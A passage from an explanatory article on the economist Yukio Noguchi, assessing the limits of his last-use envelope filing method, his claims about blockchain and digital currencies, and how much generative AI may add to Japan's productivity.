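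The other simple rules do badly when work changes. Under transposition, if you alternate between the last two envelopes on the shelf, they keep swapping places and never move forward, so every search takes ten looks. If you instead count uses and keep the most-used envelope in front, last year's main project, opened a hundred times, stays ahead of this year's until you have opened the new one a hundred times too. Sleator and Tarjan report tests on real data in which transposition did worse than counting, while move-to-front was competitive with counting and sometimes better.

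### Where the method falls short

The theorem only compares strategies that search from the front. It doesn't cover an alphabetical shelf, where you can start in the middle and halve the remaining stretch with each look. Among 100 envelopes this takes at most seven looks. *山根式袋ファイル・システム* ("The Yamane bag-file system") describes a system of this kind designed by the journalist Kazuma Yamane. Like Noguchi's, it uses one size of envelope for everything, but the envelopes stand in the order of the Japanese syllabary, so a curry recipe (カレーのレシピ) is under *ka*. Noguchi's shelf is quicker if the envelope you want is usually among the first few. You also don't have to find the right place when you put an envelope back, or remember exactly what you called it.

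Rarely used papers are a bigger difficulty. A reader of the blog Productivity501 objected in 2009 that the method makes recent files easy to find but leaves the rest effectively unfiled. The blogger, Mark Shead, replied that it obviously would not work for all files but could be useful for some types. Gros (2020), in *The Noguchi Filing System*, also considers it unsuited to large archives where people need to find things precisely.

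Clearing out the far end is also riskier than the factor of two suggests. That guarantee applies while everything stays on the shelf and each further envelope adds no more to the search than the one before. Once papers go to a storeroom, fetching one takes much longer. Sleator and Tarjan found that "least recently used" can then do much worse than a strategy that knows which papers will be needed, by a factor that depends on how much the fast memory, here the shelf, can hold. No rule without that knowledge has a better guarantee. Papers that are thrown away can't be recovered, and an owner may need a property deed that has sat untouched for twenty years.

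Noguchi's answer, according to Gros, was to take papers of lasting value off the shelf and call them "holy files". Damommio puts them in a box. The owner still has to decide what a paper is, which the method was supposed to avoid, but only years later, when they know much more about it and most of the other papers are already gone.

The method also relies on remembering roughly when you last used something. *The Noguchi Filing System*, a post on the blog Idiomdrottning by someone who has used the method for decades, describes finding an eleven-year-old contract "pretty quickly", next to break-up letters. Papers from the same period of life can evidently help you find your place. But the date on the edge can mislead, because an envelope dated five years ago and opened last week sits at the left, among the new ones. If you have forgotten opening it, you will look too far to the right and have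 to go back and read the titles one by one.

Memory helps even less in a shared office, because each colleague who uses an envelope moves it. Harford accepts that the best system depends on whether several people need to understand it. He also keeps his own financial records in neat order, since accounts arrive in a predictable form and their categories don't change much. A sorted archive makes sense for a tax office or a library for the same reasons.

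### The 2008 revision

Noguchi adapted the method to e-mail and computer search in 『超「超」整理法』 ("The Super 'Super' Organising Method"), which Hitotsubashi University's library catalogue dates to September 2008. The book's subtitle calls it a theory for greatly expanding intellectual productivity.

Computer search changes the reasons for using the method. A computer with an index can find a document without looking through the files from the front, so storage order matters much less and the theorem has little relevance. Last-use order is still convenient when you want something recent and can't think of a search term. An inbox that moves a conversation to the top whenever a new message arrives works this way.

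The case against sorting by subject is stronger for e-mail, because searching is easy and filing still takes effort. *Am I Wasting My Time Organizing Email?*, a 2011 study by Whittaker and colleagues that Harford also describes, reported that people who searched for their messages found them faster than people who clicked through folders. Whittaker had already seen the problem in 1996, when he found users with folders that held only one or two messages.

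## What has he argued about the internet, blockchain and AI?

In the late 1980s, Noguchi joined a project that compared growing industries with declining ones. The keywords in his grant record include computers, telecommunications and biotechnology, as well as steel and shipbuilding. Trust is a recurring theme in his later writing on technology. He argues that the internet favoured large companies that people already trusted because it could carry information but not money, and that blockchain removes this advantage.

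### The internet project at Tokyo

Noguchi led a study of universities and industry at his University of Tokyo centre in 1999 and 2000. KAKEN lists it as *A Study of University-Industry Linkage in New Era* and names three colleagues from the university, Mariko Fujii, Yasushi Nakayama and Fumio Kodama. Its keywords include internet technology, manufacturing, the creation of new industries and "virtual" research.

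They also include reform of the system, which fits his view that the 1940 system held back new companies. If he was right, faster networks alone would not produce new industries.

### Why blockchain impressed him

Noguchi published 『仮想通貨革命』 ("The Virtual Currency Revolution") in 2014 and 『ブロックチェーン革命』 ("The Blockchain Revolution") in 2017. The first book's subtitle means "Bitcoin is only the beginning", and its preface quotes a duke's supposed reply to Louis XVI in 1789, that this was not a revolt but a revolution. According to Kubo's review of the 2017 book for Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, Noguchi argues that the internet could not send things of economic value or establish trust, and that blockchain can do both, for currencies and also for securities, supply chains, medicine and education.

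In a lecture in Tokyo on 27 November 2018, reported by M&A Online, Noguchi answered a possible objection that the internet already carried money because people paid for online shopping by typing in a card number. He said this works only because the shop is a large company that the customer trusts not to misuse the card. Small or unknown sellers are at a disadvantage.

Digital money is hard to build without a trusted company because anyone can copy a file. Someone who pays with a file could spend the same file again elsewhere. Banks prevent this by keeping a central record of who owns what. Bitcoin, which a person or group using the name Satoshi Nakamoto proposed in 2008, has no central bookkeeper. Many computers each keep a copy of the record, the blockchain, and update it as follows:

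1. People announce their payments to the network, and computers called miners collect them into a block.
2. Each block contains the *hash* of the block before it. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a piece of data, and changing one digit of the data gives a completely different hash.
3. To add a block, a miner has to find a number that brings the block's own hash below a set limit. The only way to do this is to try one number after another, which uses a lot of electricity. The winner receives new coins.
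4. If two versions of the record exist, the computers accept the one that took more work to produce.

Someone who wants to erase an old payment therefore has to redo its block and every later one, and then overtake the honest miners, who are still adding blocks. Suppose the cheat has a share q of the computing power and the honest miners have p. If q is smaller than p, the chance of ever catching up from z blocks behind is

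(q/p)^z

A cheat who is six blocks behind and has 10 per cent of the computing power has about one chance in 530,000 of catching up. With 40 per cent, the chance is about 9 per cent, and with half or more, the cheat is certain to catch up eventually.

Noguchi called this a great advance in computer science. He said that people who could not trust each other had previously found no way to do business that requires trust, and that now they could, even assuming everyone is bad by nature. That goes slightly too far, because users still have to trust that no group of miners controls half the computing power.

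According to *仮想通貨の現状と未来* ("The present and future of virtual currency"), a paper from about 2017, however, information technology researchers saw Bitcoin as one very ordinary experiment among many. The cryptographer David Chaum had published the theory of electronic cash in 1982 and tried it out as ecash in 1994, but his system relied on a bank to check that nobody spent the same money twice. Noguchi has the stronger argument, because Bitcoin was new in doing this without a bank.

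### The technology or the coin?

Noguchi's subtitle ranks the technology above the coin, which made sense when the coin was at its most speculative. The price of a bitcoin rose from about 1,000 dollars in January 2017 to 20,000 in December. Iwashita (2018), in *仮想通貨をめぐる現状と今後* ("Virtual currency today and from now on"), recalls that economists had publicly declared its intrinsic value to be zero. Noguchi's own definition of intrinsic value for land gives the same answer, because a bitcoin earns no rent. A currency can be useful to hold even though it pays nothing, but that hardly explains a twentyfold rise within a year.

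So far, though, Bitcoin has done better than other uses of blockchain. Its price passed 100,000 dollars in December 2024, and large American fund managers now sell funds that hold it. Two of the best-known attempts to use blockchain for other purposes failed in November 2022. The Australian stock exchange stopped work on a blockchain system for settling share trades and wrote off about 250 million Australian dollars, and the shipping company Maersk and IBM announced that they would close TradeLens, their system for tracking containers. In both cases an existing organisation could already keep the records, so few users needed a system that worked without one.

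The economist Yuri Okina made what now seems the safer forecast in *ブロックチェーンは社会をどう変えるか* ("How will blockchain change society?", 2016). She also expected blockchain to become basic infrastructure for business and government, but she called it immature and advised the government to start with small trials and expand the ones that worked.

### What happened to the forecasts

Noguchi expected blockchain to cut the cost of sending money. But Bitcoin adds a block only about every ten minutes, and each block holds a few thousand payments, so people in a hurry outbid each other on fees. In December 2017 the average fee rose above 50 dollars, far too much for a small purchase such as a coffee. Stablecoins, tokens with a value fixed to an ordinary currency, can be much cheaper to send, but users still have to trust the company that issues them and promises to redeem them. Japanese shoppers mostly moved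 to phone apps such as PayPay, which started in October 2018 and keeps its own central records.

In the 2018 lecture, Noguchi said that central banks might issue digital currencies. People could then pay with central bank money and would no longer need bank deposits, so commercial banks might disappear. He also warned that the central bank would be able to see every transaction, which would end privacy. He thought this was most likely to happen in China.

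He was right about China, which began public trials of a digital yuan in 2020. The Bank of Japan started a pilot in 2023 without committing to issue a digital yen. Commercial banks have survived, partly because governments saw the same danger and designed their digital currencies to avoid it. In China, for example, the public gets digital yuan through commercial banks.

The forecast also leaves out a step. If a customer moves 1 million yen from a bank deposit into central bank money, the bank loses 1 million yen of funding for its loans. It can lend less or borrow the money elsewhere, including from the central bank, which now owes the customer 1 million yen and can lend the bank the same amount. If the bank borrows from the central bank, it can keep lending, but the central bank has much more influence over who gets credit. Noguchi has spent decades criticising that kind of influence in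 the 1940 system, so this seems a more serious objection to the idea than the disappearance of banks.

**Proof that a document existed.** Someone with a new idea can store a document's hash on a blockchain and later show that the document existed on that date, without having published it. Noguchi gave the example of an inventor whose rival patents the same idea, but the proof would help that inventor less than Noguchi suggested, because Japan grants a patent to the first person to apply, whoever thought of it first. An inventor who was already using the idea, or preparing to, may continue, and a dated document could help prove the earlier use or preparation.

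Noguchi also expected blockchain records to make selling a car as easy as renting one out. The difficulty is mostly legal. In Japan, a buyer's ownership of a registered car holds against other claimants only if it is recorded in the state register. A blockchain entry would need the same legal force, and if the government granted that, an ordinary database would work just as well.

Noguchi forecast a taxi company with no staff. AI would drive the cars, and a blockchain would handle the sharing and payments that managers now organise. He said this would happen soon.

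The part about drivers has largely come true. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a taxi service in Phoenix eight days after the lecture, with a person in the driver's seat. In 2020 it began offering the public rides there without one, and it now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. But Waymo is an ordinary company with managers, engineers and staff who help the cars remotely, and it doesn't need a blockchain to share the cars.

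The best-known attempt to replace managers, The DAO, came before the 2017 book. It was an investment fund that ran on Ethereum, another blockchain, and followed rules written in software. In June 2016 someone used a flaw in those rules to take roughly a third of its money. Most of Ethereum's users then agreed to change the record so that investors could get their money back. The rules had not covered this case, so people had to meet, argue and decide, much as managers would have.

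The 2018 thefts from the Japanese exchanges Coincheck and Tech Bureau showed a similar problem. M&A Online notes that the thieves took coins from digital wallets and never altered the blockchain itself, where entries are permanent. But this permanence also makes theft worse for the victim, because nobody controls Bitcoin's record and can cancel a fraudulent payment as a card company can.

### From data to generative AI

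In the taxi forecast, AI was only the technology that drove the car. Noguchi gave it more attention in two 2019 books, 『データ資本主義』 ("Data Capitalism") and 『「超」AI整理法』 ("The 'Super' AI Organising Method"), which brought AI into his work on filing. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, he wrote 『「超」創造法』 ("The 'Super' Creation Method", 2023), on how generative AI changes intellectual work, and 『生成AI革命』 ("The Generative AI Revolution", 2024), whose subtitle means "Society will change from its foundations".

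He also writes a regular column for Toyo Keizai Online called, roughly, "Looking beyond the economic front line". It had reached 174 articles by June 2026, and most of the headlines that spring were about interest rates, the yen, taxes and the conflict with Iran.

Noguchi wrote two columns in early 2026 after a fake virus warning took over his computer screen. According to the headline on his author page, he panicked and ChatGPT rescued him. People commonly use ChatGPT for this kind of practical help. Kawaguchi, in *AI and Employment*, cites a study by the Harvard economist David Deming and a team at OpenAI, which found that a tenth of the world's population used ChatGPT at least once a week. Only about 30 per cent of recent use was for work, and the main purposes included practical advice, finding information and writing. Chatbots are well suited to dealing with fake virus warnings because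 so many people have described the trick and how to get rid of it.

In the second column, on 15 March 2026, Noguchi called for safety standards like those for cars because, he said, fake warnings are no longer a problem for individuals to deal with alone. Carmakers have to meet safety standards before they can sell a car, and they have to recall dangerous models. The comparison is good in that few computer users can tell a real warning from a fake one, just as few drivers could check their own brakes. It is weaker in that faulty brakes are the maker's mistake, while fake warnings come from criminals who will ignore any standard. The rules would have to apply to companies that criminals depend on, such as browser makers and advertising networks.

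That proposal is about computer fraud. It doesn't show his position on regulating AI models or on whether people could lose control of them. The headlines and book titles also don't show what he thinks about AI's false answers or its effects on jobs and education.

### How much could AI add to Japan's growth?

If AI is to change society fundamentally, it should eventually have a large effect on productivity. The economist Masayuki Morikawa has measured this effect in Japan and found it to be small. He was not replying to Noguchi, but his results are hard to reconcile with the idea that an AI revolution has already happened.

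Morikawa (2025), in *人工知能の生産性効果* ("The productivity effect of artificial intelligence"), used a survey from late 2024 in which workers reported whether they used AI at work, for what share of their tasks, and how much more efficient it made them. For example, someone who uses AI for 15 per cent of their tasks and does those tasks 25 per cent more efficiently becomes a little under 4 per cent more productive overall. Only 11.7 per cent of workers used AI, and their productivity rose by an average of 3.7 per cent.

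Multiplying the two figures gives 0.43 per cent for the whole workforce. Morikawa's estimate is slightly higher, at 0.5 per cent, possibly because people who use AI tend to earn more and so count for more in the economy. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on macroeconomic productivity*, he puts the gain at 0.5 to 0.6 per cent. He expects the gain to grow, but by less and less, and thinks AI may widen inequality in the near term because well-paid and highly educated workers adopt it first.

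These figures compare a Japan that uses AI to one that doesn't, so they describe a one-time increase, not a yearly growth rate. Forecasts for other countries are usually yearly, and Morikawa lists three sets, by Acemoglu, by Aghion and Bunel, and by Filippucci and colleagues. Small differences in yearly rates matter a great deal if they continue for ten years.

| Forecast | Extra productivity growth per year (percentage points) | Total gain after ten years |
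|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (United States) | less than 0.1 | less than 1% |
| Filippucci and colleagues | 0.3 to 0.6 | 3% to 6% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.1 to 1.2 | 1% to 13% |

Even a modest gain would be noticeable in Japan, where productivity is growing by less than 0.5 per cent a year, according to Morikawa in RIETI's *How Much Does AI Raise Productivity?* (2026). He warns that his calculation is mechanical, rests on limited information and cannot predict how AI itself will develop. People also hope that automation will relieve Japan's severe labour shortages, as Morikawa (2026) notes in a paper on the machinery industry.

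Wider use alone would not produce a revolution. If every worker in Japan had used AI in late 2024 and gained as much as the existing users, productivity would have had a one-time rise of 3.7 per cent. To add one percentage point a year for a decade, AI would have to make the average worker about 10 per cent more productive. That could easily happen if AI takes over whole jobs or speeds up research, but a survey of workers' own efficiency cannot capture either effect well. The tools have also improved a great deal since 2024, so Morikawa's figure is better evidence of Japan's slow start than of the eventual gain.

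Noguchi's 『リープフロッグ』 ("Leapfrog", 2020) is about how a country that lags in one technology can overtake others by skipping it and going straight to the next. Countries with few telephone lines did this with mobile phones. Generative AI looks like a good candidate for leapfrogging, because a company can start using it without building much equipment of its own. But a country has to adopt the new technology quickly to leapfrog, and in late 2024 nearly nine in ten Japanese workers were not using AI at work.
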